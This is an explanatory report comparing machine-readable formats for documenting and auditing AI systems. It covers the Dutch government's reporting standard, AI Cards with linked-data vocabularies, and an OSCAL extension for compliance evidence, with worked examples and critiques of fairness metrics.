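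Answers are also free text, which is harder to avoid. The Dutch government's *Fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment* (2022), an English edition of the earlier IAMA, describes the assessment as a tool for discussion between people in different roles, including lawyers, data scientists and sometimes a citizen panel. Limiting answers to "yes" and "no" would lose most of what they discussed, but the card also compresses the discussion. If the lawyer and the data scientist disagree, the standard provides one answer and a field for remarks. It also has no field for the outcome. According to the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), the current edition, the responsible official has to decide whether to accept any remaining risks, but an assessment card can record that decision only as another question and answer.

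The field names are in English, but the AI Act classification has fixed options only in Dutch, such as "gebruiksverantwoordelijke" for a deployer. Dutch officials see the words they know from the law, and a program can match the exact text. A German regulator's software would need a translation table, which would stop working if the Dutch wording changed. Language-neutral codes with a label in each language would avoid both problems. The "state" of a requirement or measure has no fixed options, so one municipality can write "done" where another writes "voldaan".

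The standard went through 14 alpha versions. Some only added fields, such as the one for the AI Act in 0.1a10, but 0.1a13 changed how a card stores references, so software written for an earlier version may not read them correctly. The documentation also has errors. The description calls the one required field `schema_version`, but the template calls it `version`, so a card based on the template will fail validation if the schema follows the description.

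### No link from the answer to the test

The most serious gap for an auditor is that nothing in the chatbot's record links the answer "At least 90% in each language, and it is" to a test. In version 0.1a14, an answer can include remarks, authors, a timestamp and an identifier for its question, but it has no field for evidence. A. de Vries could write "see the Polish accuracy figure" under remarks, which a colleague could follow but a program could not reliably follow.

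Adding a field for evidence would not be enough, because the accuracy figure has no identifier for the field to point to. A repair has to change both places:

```yaml
metrics:
  - id: accuracy-pl            # new
    value: "0.71"
contents:
  - answer: At least 90% in each language, and it is.
    evidence: [accuracy-pl]    # new
```

A program could then list every answer that cites no test and mark an answer for review whenever someone repeats the test behind it. It still could not detect that 0.71 contradicts the answer, because the 90% threshold is inside a sentence and would need its own field. Other tests have the same problem. Digital Government reported in July 2026 on NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for bias. A municipality could put the figures from such a test on a model card, but the metric has no field for the limit the municipality set beforehand.

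A field for a link should be optional, because many answers rest on law or judgement rather than a test, and people who have to cite something will cite anything. This is a poor reason to leave the field out altogether, since nearly everything else in the standard is optional.

The ministry has since renamed the format and given it its own repository. MinBZK's *Algorithm Reporting Standard* introduces it with the same three cards and the same three extensions to Hugging Face's format and does not mention a link between answers and tests.

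### To and from the algorithm register

The Dutch government has a public register of the algorithms it uses. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Anyone can download the descriptions as Excel or CSV files. MinBZK's *TAD Conversion Tool* can turn the whole register into system cards with one command. It can also turn the Toetsingskader algoritmes, an audit framework in Excel from the Netherlands Court of Audit, into an assessment card.

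The tool's documentation does not list what is lost in conversion, but the formats give some idea. If an entry in the register's impact assessment field only names an assessment, the converter has no questions and answers to put in an assessment card, so it would have to put the name elsewhere or drop it. With the audit framework, anything other than a question, answer or remark has no field of its own.

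The tool also produces cards in version 0.1a3, but the provenance field, which shows that a card came from another file, first appeared in 0.1a4. A converted card therefore has no standard place to record that it came from the register. It also lacks the fields for the AI Act, requirements and measures, which the team added later. The tool reads register entries up to version 1.0.0 of the register's own format, while MinBZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) is a consultation draft of version 1.0.10.

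Conversion in the opposite direction is newer. MinBZK's *Algorithm Management Toolkit (AMT)*, the toolkit's code repository, shows that developers added support for publishing to the register in February 2026. This conversion probably loses more information, because a register entry is a description for the public with a fixed text structure, according to Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). The chatbot's purpose and legal basis fit easily into such an entry. The 0.71 for Polish would be included only if someone wrote it into a sentence, and the full IAMA answers would probably be left out. That may be right for citizens who want to know what a chatbot does, but a researcher comparing accuracy across municipalities will need the original cards.

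### Use in 2026

The ministry does not seem to have published figures on how many organisations use the toolkit. In August 2026 the toolkit's repository still described the live website as a demo, and most changes since February had been routine maintenance, such as updates to the outside software it depends on. The register's growth since July 2025, when it held 1,034 descriptions, does not show that organisations use the toolkit, because they can fill in the register's own web form instead.

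Two government audits from October 2026 show obstacles the toolkit faces. The central government's audit service examined the Algorithm Framework, the source of the toolkit's requirements and instruments, at eight national bodies, including the tax authority. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that six of the eight had barely known the framework beforehand, and that staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose, so model cards for the others would have contained little useful information.

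The auditors suggested a decision tree that shows an organisation which requirements apply to its type of algorithm and stage of development. This would extend an idea the ministry has tried, since the toolkit already stores a path through a decision tree for the AI Act. One of the bodies recorded who was responsible for each algorithm, not just for the organisation as a whole. The auditors thought this was more work but brought accountability closer to the people doing the job. The system card can hold the same information, since it has fields for who is accountable for each measure, who carries it out and who reviews it.

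The other audit covered 37 register entries from ten national bodies. Administrative fields were almost always correct, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries at all. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost nothing but advantages. The system card has the same single text field for the pros and cons of using the system, and a list of only advantages would pass validation there too. Separate fields for advantages and disadvantages would at least let a program find entries with no disadvantages listed.

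## AI Cards and shared vocabularies

The Dutch reporting standard stores most answers as sentences, so a program can find an answer about discrimination only if it contains the right words. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each risk, and each harm that could follow from it, an identifier that programs can recognise. An AI Card describes one use of an AI system in two forms, a one-page visual summary for people and linked data for programs. The team, from two Dublin universities and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wanted a summary that providers could share more freely than their Annex IV documentation, which is long and often confidential.

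The example in *AI Cards* is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams. It tracks head pose, gaze and points on the face, and raises an alarm if, for example, a student looks away from the screen or a third person is in the room. An instructor then decides what to do.

### Nine sections on one page

| Section | What it covers | Example from Proctify |
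|---|---|---|
| General information | Version, techniques, provider and developer | Version 1.0.2, deep learning, made by "AIEduX" |
| Intended use | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer and people affected | A university detects prohibited behaviour by students in tests |
| Key components | Models and datasets, with links to their documentation | A behaviour model and its training data |
| Data processing | Types of personal data, and any data protection assessment | Webcam video of faces |
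| Human involvement | What users and affected people know and can control | Students, instructors and anyone else in the room |
| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, and types of control | Possible harm to students' mental health and rights |
| Quality | A chart of accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and similar qualities | Precision and recall of the alarms |
| Planned changes | What will change, how often and with what effect | A change of model |
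| Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct | The GDPR and ISO/IEC 42001 |

The section on human involvement covers people whom most documentation leaves out. For example, a flatmate who walks past the webcam is an unintended subject of Proctify and may not know it. The card separates intended from unintended involvement and shows whether people know that an AI system is in use. It also shows whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output, or opt out of it.

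The risk profile is much less specific. According to the paper, Proctify may be less accurate for students with darker skin and may raise more false alarms for students who wear glasses. It makes more errors of both kinds for students whose health or disability affects their facial behaviour, and instructors may trust it too much. The visual card omits such details so that a company can publish it without disclosing sensitive information. A student could learn from the card that Proctify poses some risk to fundamental rights, but not which students bear that risk. The linked data can include those details, but few students can read it.

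### How linked data works

Linked data breaks a description into statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. One example is "Proctify has the risk of lower accuracy for darker skin". The object of one statement can be the subject of another, so the statements form a network. Every subject, relation and object has an identifier that looks like a web address, except objects that are plain values such as dates.

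The identifiers come from shared vocabularies. A vocabulary that also defines how its terms relate to each other is an ontology. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues built two for this purpose, which they describe in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts, such as "risk" and "impact", and the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 narrower terms, such as "student". For personal data, the cards use terms from the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains.

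Here is a simplified encoding of the first Proctify risk in Turtle, a text format for linked data. The names of the consequence, the impact and the data processing are invented.

```turtle
@prefix ex:   <https://example.com/proctify#> .
@prefix airo: <https://w3id.org/airo#> .
@prefix vair: <https://w3id.org/vair#> .
@prefix dpv:  <https://w3id.org/dpv#> .

ex:proctify a airo:AISystem ;
    airo:hasRisk ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin ;
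    airo:hasRiskControl ex:bias_testing ;
    dpv:hasProcessing ex:webcam_analysis .

ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin a airo:Risk ;
    airo:hasConsequence ex:wrong_alarms .

ex:wrong_alarms a airo:Consequence ;
    airo:hasImpact ex:unequal_treatment .

ex:unequal_treatment a airo:Impact ;
    airo:hasImpactOnStakeholder vair:Student ;
    airo:hasImpactOnArea vair:RightToNondiscrimination .

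ex:webcam_analysis a dpv:Processing ;
    dpv:hasData ex:facial_video ;
    dpv:hasLegalBasis ex:student_consent .
```

The first four lines define abbreviations, so `airo:Risk` is short for `https://w3id.org/airo#Risk`. The letter `a` means "is a". A semicolon introduces another statement about the same subject, and a full stop ends the group. One sentence about a risk and one about consent have become 14 statements, but the encoding leaves out the word "may". The provider would have to add a statement about likelihood to keep that meaning.

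### A question for 200 files

Suppose a regulator has files like this for 200 exam systems and wants to find every risk to non-discrimination for which the provider has recorded no control. SPARQL, the standard query language for linked data, can express that in a few lines (without the abbreviations):

```sparql
SELECT ?system ?risk
WHERE {
  ?system airo:hasRisk ?risk .
  ?risk airo:hasConsequence ?consequence .
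  ?consequence airo:hasImpact ?impact .
  ?impact airo:hasImpactOnArea vair:RightToNondiscrimination .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?control airo:modifiesRiskConcept ?risk }
}
```

The words with question marks are blanks that the program fills in wherever it finds matching statements. This query would not work on free-text fields, because a search for "discrimination" would miss "less accurate for darker skin" and return "we see no risk of discrimination". A language model could sort most such sentences correctly, but the regulator would have the model's interpretation instead of the provider's declaration.

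The query lists Proctify's risk, although the company does test for bias. The encoding above attaches bias testing to the system as a whole, as the team's own published extract does, and the query looks for a control attached to the risk. One more statement would fix this:

```turtle
ex:bias_testing airo:modifiesRiskConcept
    ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin .
```

So a result means only that nobody recorded a control for that risk in the expected place. The doctoral thesis *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) has a less strict query that also accepts controls attached to the consequence or the impact.

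### Two auditors and one risk

One auditor of Proctify might report "skin-tone bias" and another "unequal error rates". If both link their findings to `vair:RightToNondiscrimination`, a program can group the findings without interpreting either phrase.

It still can't identify them as the same risk. In the example, the risk's identifier begins with `ex:`, which means the provider made it up. VAIR has 44 sources of risk and seven areas of impact but no standard entry for this risk, so each auditor would invent an identifier. Someone would then have to add a statement that the two are equivalent. The auditors might also choose different areas of impact, since the 2024 paper lists students' dignity, mental health and future careers among the things at stake.

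A shared vocabulary also can't show whether a statement is true. Proctify's published data include the statement that the system complies with the GDPR, which would look the same whether a regulator or a salesperson wrote it. The data also describe a version dated September 2023 as conforming to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO did not publish until that December. The error is harmless in an invented example, but a vocabulary check would not catch it because every term is correct.

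### Who decides the terms

"Risk" has competing definitions. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. ISO's risk vocabulary defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote a third definition for AIRO in terms of uncertainty that could cause harm. An auditor who disagrees with this definition can still look it up to see what "risk" means in a file that uses AIRO.

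The researchers chose the first terms themselves, drawing on ISO standards and seven versions of the Act. When lawmakers removed some uses from the high-risk list, the team kept the matching terms in VAIR, so a purpose listed there is not necessarily high-risk under the Act. They later proposed both vocabularies to the W3C group that develops DPV. The group, which decides by consensus, created new extensions for AI and for the Act and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk.

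That gives more people a say, but the group has no legal authority and its vocabulary is not a formal W3C standard. If the official European standards for the Act use different terms, the vocabularies will have to change. AIRO and VAIR are still available separately, so one concept can now have two identifiers. By July 2026 the team had found only two studies that reuse AIRO through DPV, including the Eticas risk taxonomy.

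Identifiers also need careful maintenance. The online specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, gives the same identifier to "locality of use" (where people use a system) and "mode of output controllability" (how much control they have over its output). This is probably a copying error in the web page, but a developer who copied the identifiers from it would use the same one for the exam hall where a system is used and for a student's ability to challenge its alarms.

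### Keeping the card and the data consistent

If people write the two versions separately, the versions will eventually become inconsistent. A provider might replace Proctify's model and update the linked data but forget the visual card. Golpayegani therefore proposes using queries to fill the card automatically from the data, so people only have to edit one version.

This works when the card is generated, but a university may keep a saved copy while the provider goes on changing the data. The card's version, issue date and link to the data help a careful reader notice that the data has changed, but a hash of the data file would show exactly which version of the data the card came from. The queries can also leave things out. If the provider records a new risk in a form that no query looks for, the risk won't appear on the card.

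As with the Eticas leaflet, generating a card from data also copies any mistakes in the data. The prose description of Proctify mentions head pose, gaze and points on the face, but not identifying anyone. The linked data list its capability as "facial recognition", which usually means identifying people and can raise different legal questions. Someone writing the card by hand might have described the capability correctly, and the mismatch with the data would have been a warning. A generated card would repeat the error, so there would be no mismatch to notice. Generating the card is still the better method, but someone who knows the system should check the card before the provider publishes it.

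### What 50 people thought

Golpayegani surveyed 50 people in three rounds: 23 students on a data governance course, 18 members of the research centre where Golpayegani did the doctorate, and nine people from industry, policy and standards. Overall, 86% found the visual card useful or very useful for conveying key information. Most also thought the machine-readable version had some use, especially in establishing a common language. Four of the 23 students did not think the cards would be valuable for communicating with the public.

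The survey also used the System Usability Scale, which turns ten ratings into a score from 0 to 100. In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues reported a score of 66.3 for the students. The mean for all 50 people was 62.95, which implies about 60 for the researchers and practitioners. The thesis calls the overall mean fairly good, although usability researchers commonly treat 68 as average. The scale was designed for interactive software, so the comparison is rough.

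These results are all participants' opinions. Participants saw an explanation and the Proctify example, but the study did not measure whether they understood the card or could find a fact on it faster than in a document. It also did not test how easily people can fill in a card, because the thesis focused on generating cards automatically. But someone has to enter the facts before a query can retrieve them, and the 14 statements above suggest that entering them is the hard part.

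Golpayegani improved the card in response to the comments by adding the source of the data, the legal basis for processing it, the hardware and the system's entry in the EU database. Students had also asked for the system's limitations and test dates. An auditor would probably find those more useful, but they are not among the listed changes.

### Later work and official use

The thesis also turns the five facts under "Intended use" into rules for automatically recognising high-risk systems. Several papers from Nokia Bell Labs have adopted this five-part description, and one tested it with AI practitioners and compliance experts. IBM researchers have reused AIRO in a tool for managing AI risks. In their 2026 review, Golpayegani and colleagues found that 22 of the 63 works citing the AIRO paper and 8 of the 58 citing the VAIR paper reused AIRO or VAIR in some form.

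Some of these works imported the vocabularies as data, while others only consulted them as lists of concepts. Citations show that researchers are interested in the format, but not that auditors can work with it.

Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026) go further towards full documentation in *AIDOC-AP*. They turned Annex IV into 22 requirements and about 50 questions that should be answerable from a linked-data file, and tried the result on an AI system in use. They also used a language model to match their terms to those in AIRO, VAIR and other vocabularies, and people reviewed each match.

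In one of their examples, two vocabularies define the term "Dataset" differently, which shows why that review matters. One defines it as data for training, validation or testing, and the other as data that a single agent has published or curated. Training data that three companies compiled together would fit the first definition but perhaps not the second. The language model also scored how well the new vocabulary covers each requirement, but nobody has checked those scores against expert judgement.

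No authority appears to require AI Cards or to have adopted them as an official format. The Joint Research Centre lists *AI Cards* among its publications, but the paper states that its views are not an official position of the Commission. Luxembourg's assessment software for regulatory sandboxes bases its system profile on the cards. The cards could also be used for the EU database of high-risk systems, which the Act requires to be machine-readable. Golpayegani designed a catalogue format for this database, but considers another format a possible candidate once it is extended to cover whole AI systems. That format already has the Commission's support.

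## Security-control files adapted to AI (OSCAL)

With an AI Card, a provider can link a risk to the control meant to reduce it. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a file format for security audits whose development NIST leads, can also record whether the control passed its test and what the organisation will do if it failed. In April 2026, *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, by Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte and three researchers at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, proposed adapting OSCAL to AI. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the software used in the paper. The paper declares this interest and the code is open source, but its two trials are still a developer's tests of its own product.

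### From catalogue to remediation plan

OSCAL has eight models for describing controls, such as "encrypt stored customer data", and how they are implemented and assessed. Each model is a type of file with its own schema. The examples in this table are for an imaginary bank that uses AI to score loan applicants.

| Model | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | A library of controls | "Loan decisions must not disadvantage either gender" |
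| Profile | The controls that apply in one context, with any adjustments | The bank's selection of controls for credit scoring |
| Control mapping | How controls in one framework relate to those in another | The gender control overlaps with Article 10 of the EU AI Act |
| Component definition | How one part of a system meets certain controls | A software library that logs every decision |
| System security plan | How the whole system meets the controls in a profile | The bank's description of its scoring system |
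| Assessment plan | What assessors will test, when and how | Compare approval rates by gender every month |
| Assessment results | Evidence and findings | Women's approval rate is 74% of men's, so the control is not satisfied |
| Plan of action and milestones (the remediation plan) | Problems that the system's owner still has to fix | Retrain the model by 1 June |

According to NIST's *Layers and Models*, an OSCAL catalogue can hold controls from any framework that consists of controls, not just security frameworks. Each file refers to the files it builds on, so a program can trace a finding back to the original control. The mapping model records whether two requirements are equivalent, one is a subset of the other, or they only overlap. It could therefore serve the same purpose as documents such as the crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI framework.

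OSCAL can record several details that the Dutch government's standard leaves out. The reference documentation of the OSCAL Foundation, a non-profit that supports the format, lists fields for when an assessor collected the evidence and when that evidence expires. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change, and an expiry date partly achieves this. NIST's *Assessment Plan Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference* also provides for hashes of linked files, so a reader could tell if someone edited a test log after the audit.

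### Official use in the United States and Germany

OSCAL's main official use has been in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies. FedRAMP's own documents describe a much looser arrangement than Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, who write that FedRAMP mandates OSCAL for all approvals.

The timeline in OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) lists the first OSCAL submissions in 2022 and "OSCAL Shut Down" in 2025. In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed requiring cloud companies on its older approval route, Rev5, to supply machine-readable data, with OSCAL as part of the solution. Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) therefore limited the full requirement to the highest security class, starting in 2027. Other services may supply most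 of their information as semi-structured text, but no longer as Word or Excel files.

FedRAMP's final rules (2026), launched in June, require JSON files that follow FedRAMP's own schema wherever a rule includes one. In a preview of those rules, FedRAMP (2026) also told agencies to ensure their compliance software can read and write both OSCAL and JSON. So OSCAL has official support, but it doesn't seem to be compulsory for cloud companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP will accept no new certifications through the Rev5 route from 11 June 2027. Every application on the newer route, 20x, must include machine-readable data.

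*Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) provides its basic security catalogue, IT-Grundschutz, in OSCAL. Publishing a catalogue is the easiest use of the format, because only one organisation has to convert one set of requirements. The BSI's catalogue doesn't show that German companies exchange audit results in OSCAL.

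### Sixteen properties for AI

An OSCAL property is a name and a value that someone attaches to part of a file. The proposal adds 16 of them to describe checks on AI systems:

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| Define the check | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `evaluation_method` |
| Set when it runs and on what | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_window`, `target_type` |
| Set how serious a failure is and what happens next | `severity`, `enforcement_mode` |
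| Link the check to the organisation's plans | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `objective_id`, `policy_id` |
| Give reasons for the limit | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

Here is a shortened and rearranged version of the team's gender check for credit data:

```yaml
control-id: credit-data-bias
props:
  - {name: risk_id, value: R-042}
  - {name: metric_key, value: disparate_impact}
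  - {name: threshold, value: "0.8"}
  - {name: operator, value: ">="}
  - {name: enforcement_mode, value: block}
  - {name: threshold_justification,
     value: "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)"}
```

A program can read from this that the ratio must be at least 0.8 and that training should stop if it is lower. In the Dutch record of the housing chatbot, the 90% limit was written only in prose.

### Evidence from a training run

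Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that when an auditor asks for proof, the evidence is often six months old. Their remedy is to collect it automatically whenever a developer trains the model:

1. A compliance officer writes a policy file with the checks and limits.
2. A developer adds two commands to the training script. One starts the monitoring and the other applies the policy.
3. The software looks up each metric in a library of 104 functions, calculates it and compares it with the limit. The measurement becomes an "observation" and the comparison becomes a "finding", either satisfied or not satisfied.
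4. Seven probes record the circumstances, including hashes of the data and the model, the software versions, the hardware and the carbon emissions.
5. If a check fails, the software adds a risk to the results and an open item to the remediation plan. Depending on the enforcement mode, it also logs the failure, issues a warning or stops the training.

The hashes tie the results to one version of the model, which the documented fields in AI Verify can't do. But the developer controls the run and the evidence is stored in a local folder, so a developer could train the model ten times, delete nine folders and hand over the one in which everything passed. To rule this out, an auditor needs the software to send each result to an independent party as the run finishes.

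### Five checks on a credit model

For the first trial, the team trained a simple statistical model on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 people with 20 features each. The team ran three checks on the data before training and two on the model afterwards.

| Check | What it measures | Value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Size of the smaller class divided by the larger | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
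| Gender disparate impact | One gender's rate of an outcome divided by the other's | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age disparate impact | The same, for age groups | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | Share of correct predictions | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender demographic parity difference | Gap between men and women in how often the model predicts an outcome | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

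The limit for the gender ratio comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies issued in 1978 for judging how employers select staff. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants should therefore hire at least 40% of female applicants or be ready to explain the difference.

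The table's ratio of 0.818 is a narrow pass. But the text of the paper gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and these produce a different answer:

27.68 / 35.16 = 0.787, which is a fail

The paper gives both ratios but doesn't explain why they differ. Perhaps they come from different parts of the dataset. The generated results list only one risk from the checks before training, for age, so the software evidently treated the gender check as passed.

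A more basic problem is what "positive" means. If it meant good credit, women would be doing better than men. It almost certainly means bad credit. The standard version of German Credit labels 700 people as good risks and 300 as bad, and 300 / 700 gives exactly the class imbalance in the table. The two rates also fit these totals, since they correspond to 109 of 310 women and 191 of 690 men, or 300 people together. The same people give two different ratios:

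| Outcome counted | Women | Men | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit | 109 of 310 (35.16%) | 191 of 690 (27.68%) | 0.787 (fail) |
| Good credit | 201 of 310 (64.84%) | 499 of 690 (72.32%) | 0.897 (pass) |

The four-fifths rule compares rates of favourable outcomes, so the relevant ratio is about 0.90, and the data pass more comfortably than the published table suggests. The 0.787 ratio counts bad credit instead. A bank that mistook it for a ratio of favourable outcomes would conclude that men were disadvantaged, although women have the worse credit labels.

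The difference between the two rates doesn't have this problem, because it is 7.48 percentage points whichever outcome someone counts. The gender check after training uses a difference, so its 0.012 means the same thing either way.

NIST's schema can't catch the mix-up. None of the 16 properties states which outcome is favourable. The developer may have set this in the training script, but the auditor who receives the results would not see it there. Two banks could send in 0.787 and 0.897 for identical data, and both files would pass validation. (Benchmark scores can be ambiguous in the same way.) One more property would fix it:

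```yaml
- {name: favourable_outcome, value: "good credit"}   # new
```

Even the corrected ratio describes only how the dataset labels people. The four-fifths rule is about decisions, in this case whom the bank would lend to, so the obvious way to apply it would be to compare the finished model's approval rates for men and women.

### Reasons for a limit

AI Verify's report gives no limit to compare a fairness result with. Under the OSCAL proposal, the file should state both a limit and the reason for it, which may be the proposal's best idea. Anyone who reads "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)" in the file can object that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) deals with jobs, while the trial is about loans under EU law. The rule could still be a sensible choice, but the bank would have to argue for it, perhaps using the record of consultation that another of the new properties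 can point to.

The paper doesn't justify the other limits in the trial. It doesn't explain why the limit is 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender, or which age groups the check compares. The accuracy limit is a bigger problem, because a useless model could meet it. In the dataset, 70% of people are good risks, so a model that called everyone a good risk would be right about 70% of the time and would reach the accuracy limit, allowing for chance variation in the test sample. It would also pass the gender check with a perfect score of 0, because it would treat men and women identically.

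A program could list every check whose justification is empty, or every bank that relies on the same outdated guideline, but it can't judge whether a justification is good.

### From a failed check to a remedy

The four linking properties connect a failed check to the organisation's records. In the paper's example, a gender ratio of 0.65 falls below the minimum of 0.80. The check's identifiers lead to a treatment (reweight the training data), a risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), an objective (non-discriminatory credit decisions) and the policy behind them. An auditor can also follow the links in reverse to look for risks that no check covers.

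In the trial, the age check failed. The software recorded the failure as a risk, with the metric, its value of 0.286 and the limit of 0.50, and opened an item in the remediation plan. If the check had been set to block, the failure would have stopped training.

The team then reweighted the data by gender, the check that had passed. The weight for each person is:

weight = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Here P(g) is the share of people with that person's gender, P(y) is the share with the same credit label, and P(g, y) is the share with both. Women make up 31% of the dataset, people with bad credit 30%, and women with bad credit 10.9%. If gender and credit were unrelated, women with bad credit would make up 0.31 × 0.30 = 9.3%. Each woman in this group therefore gets a weight of 9.3 / 10.9, or about 0.85, and has less influence on the model.

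After reweighting, the gap between men and women in the model's predictions was 0.012. The paper describes this as a drop but doesn't give the gap without reweighting, so we can't tell how much reweighting helped. It leaves the age problem for a later cycle. The trial therefore shows a failed check leading to an open item in a file, but not a repair, a second test or the closing of the item. It also doesn't show a person accepting responsibility for it. Software can open a remediation item by itself, but a bank has to decide who will fix the problem and by when.

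The links are useful only if they point to the right records. A program can check that risk R-042 exists in the bank's risk register. If someone typed R-024 by mistake and that risk exists too, the link will work but lead to the wrong risk.

### The policy file and NIST's schema

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that their results files pass validation against NIST's schema. They don't report this for the policy file, which contains the checks and limits, and the excerpt of it they print does not match NIST's model.

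The excerpt is labelled as an assessment plan and has a `title` and a list called `control-implementations` directly beneath that label. NIST's format reference allows nine elements at that level, and neither of these is among them. A title belongs in the file's metadata, and `control-implementations` comes from the model for component definitions. The team abridged the excerpt for space, which would explain missing fields but not extra ones. Unless they also rearranged it for print, other OSCAL software may well reject the policy file. NIST's *Well-formed Data Formats and Valid OSCAL* counts data as OSCAL only if it is valid.

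NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* also requires every assessment plan to refer to a system security plan, the file that describes the system under assessment. The paper doesn't mention the system security plan model, and its count of six OSCAL models also omits control mapping.

The new properties need a small repair as well. NIST's *Extending OSCAL Models with Props and Links* tells organisations to put names they invent in their own namespace, a web address that shows who defined the name, as the prefixes do in the data behind an AI Card. Software assumes that NIST defined any property without one. The printed excerpt has no namespaces, so two companies could each add a `severity` property with a different scale, and a program would have no way to tell them apart. The corrected form is only slightly longer:

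```yaml
- name: severity
  ns: https://example.com/ai-assurance
  value: high
```

Property values are also plain text, which causes the same problem as for metrics in the Dutch standard. The team could publish extra validation rules for its 16 properties, and anyone exchanging these files would need them.

### A medical scan and 37 unpublished results

The second trial used a model that marks 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. The team downloaded the finished model, as a hospital might, and ran it with the same two commands. The policy covered sensitivity, specificity and the Dice coefficient, which measures how far the region that the model marks overlaps with the correct one:

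Dice = 2 × shared area / (area marked by the model + correct area)

A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. For a 3D scan, the score uses volumes instead of areas. The policy called for separate results by age and gender, and the software produced 37 rows.

The paper doesn't give the values or limits in those rows. The trial is decent evidence that the software can handle a very different kind of model without code changes, but it provides no evidence that the checks would catch a bad model. The paper also doesn't give the size of each age group, which was a weak point of the ITU and WHO group's retinopathy audit.

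The system's legal classification is also doubtful. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues place it under point 5(a) of Annex III to the EU AI Act, which covers access to public benefits and services. AI in medical devices normally counts as high-risk through Annex I, where the rules start to apply eight months later than under Annex III.

The team hasn't tried its approach on language models. It defined properties for monitoring a system after launch, but the monitoring software doesn't exist yet.

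### Why not a new format?

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give three reasons for extending OSCAL to AI. OSCAL already has validators, converters and institutional users. NIST maintains both OSCAL and a widely used AI risk framework, so an official AI version is plausible. And one file can refer to controls from the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, so a company doesn't have to document the same check three times.

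The last reason is the most convincing, because a bank that measures one gender gap for three frameworks should only have to record it once. OSCAL also keeps measurements, findings, risks and remedies separate. That structure took years to develop, and anyone designing a new format would have to recreate it. OSCAL's properties also let people add information without breaking the format, whereas the Dutch team's changes broke Hugging Face's format.

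The argument from existing users is weaker. FedRAMP has supported OSCAL unevenly, and its rules now rely partly on its own schemas. It is also replacing the traditional remediation plan for Rev5 services with a different process for handling vulnerabilities. Ordinary OSCAL software doesn't recognize the 16 new properties. It ignores them, as the paper points out, which prevents errors. But an auditor with a standard tool could open the gender check and read its description, while the tool couldn't apply the limit.

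Kunz and colleagues suggest a lighter connection, since OSCAL's assessment activities are written for people and can't be executed by a computer. They would keep the executable tests in a shared public repository, give each test an identifier and a version number, and put only the identifier in the OSCAL file. Two auditors who cite the same identifier would then run the same code. In the Spanish proposal, by contrast, `disparate_impact` means whatever the function in one company's library calculates. The team could combine both ideas by keeping its limits and justifications in the file and moving its metric definitions to a public repository.

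If a company already keeps its security controls in OSCAL, it makes sense to extend those files to AI. A municipality with one chatbot would have to learn OSCAL's eight models to record a handful of tests, and complaints from American cloud companies suggest that this is a real burden. A simpler file would probably suit the municipality better, provided that someone can convert it to OSCAL later.

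### Controls that need a person

NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language* promises that automation can cut audits from months to minutes. That is believable for checks that compare two numbers, such as 0.795 and 0.70, but less so for the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement. To check that requirement, an auditor may have to ask loan officers whether they ever overrule the model and what happens to them if they do.

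The proposal allows for this, since `evaluation_method` can be automated, manual or hybrid. But both trials describe only automated checks, so the manual option remains untested. OSCAL's results model can hold such evidence in the same form as a test result. Here is an invented and simplified example:

```yaml
observations:
  - description: >
      Four of six loan officers did not know
      how to overrule a score.
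    methods: [INTERVIEW]
    collected: "2026-05-12T14:00:00Z"
```

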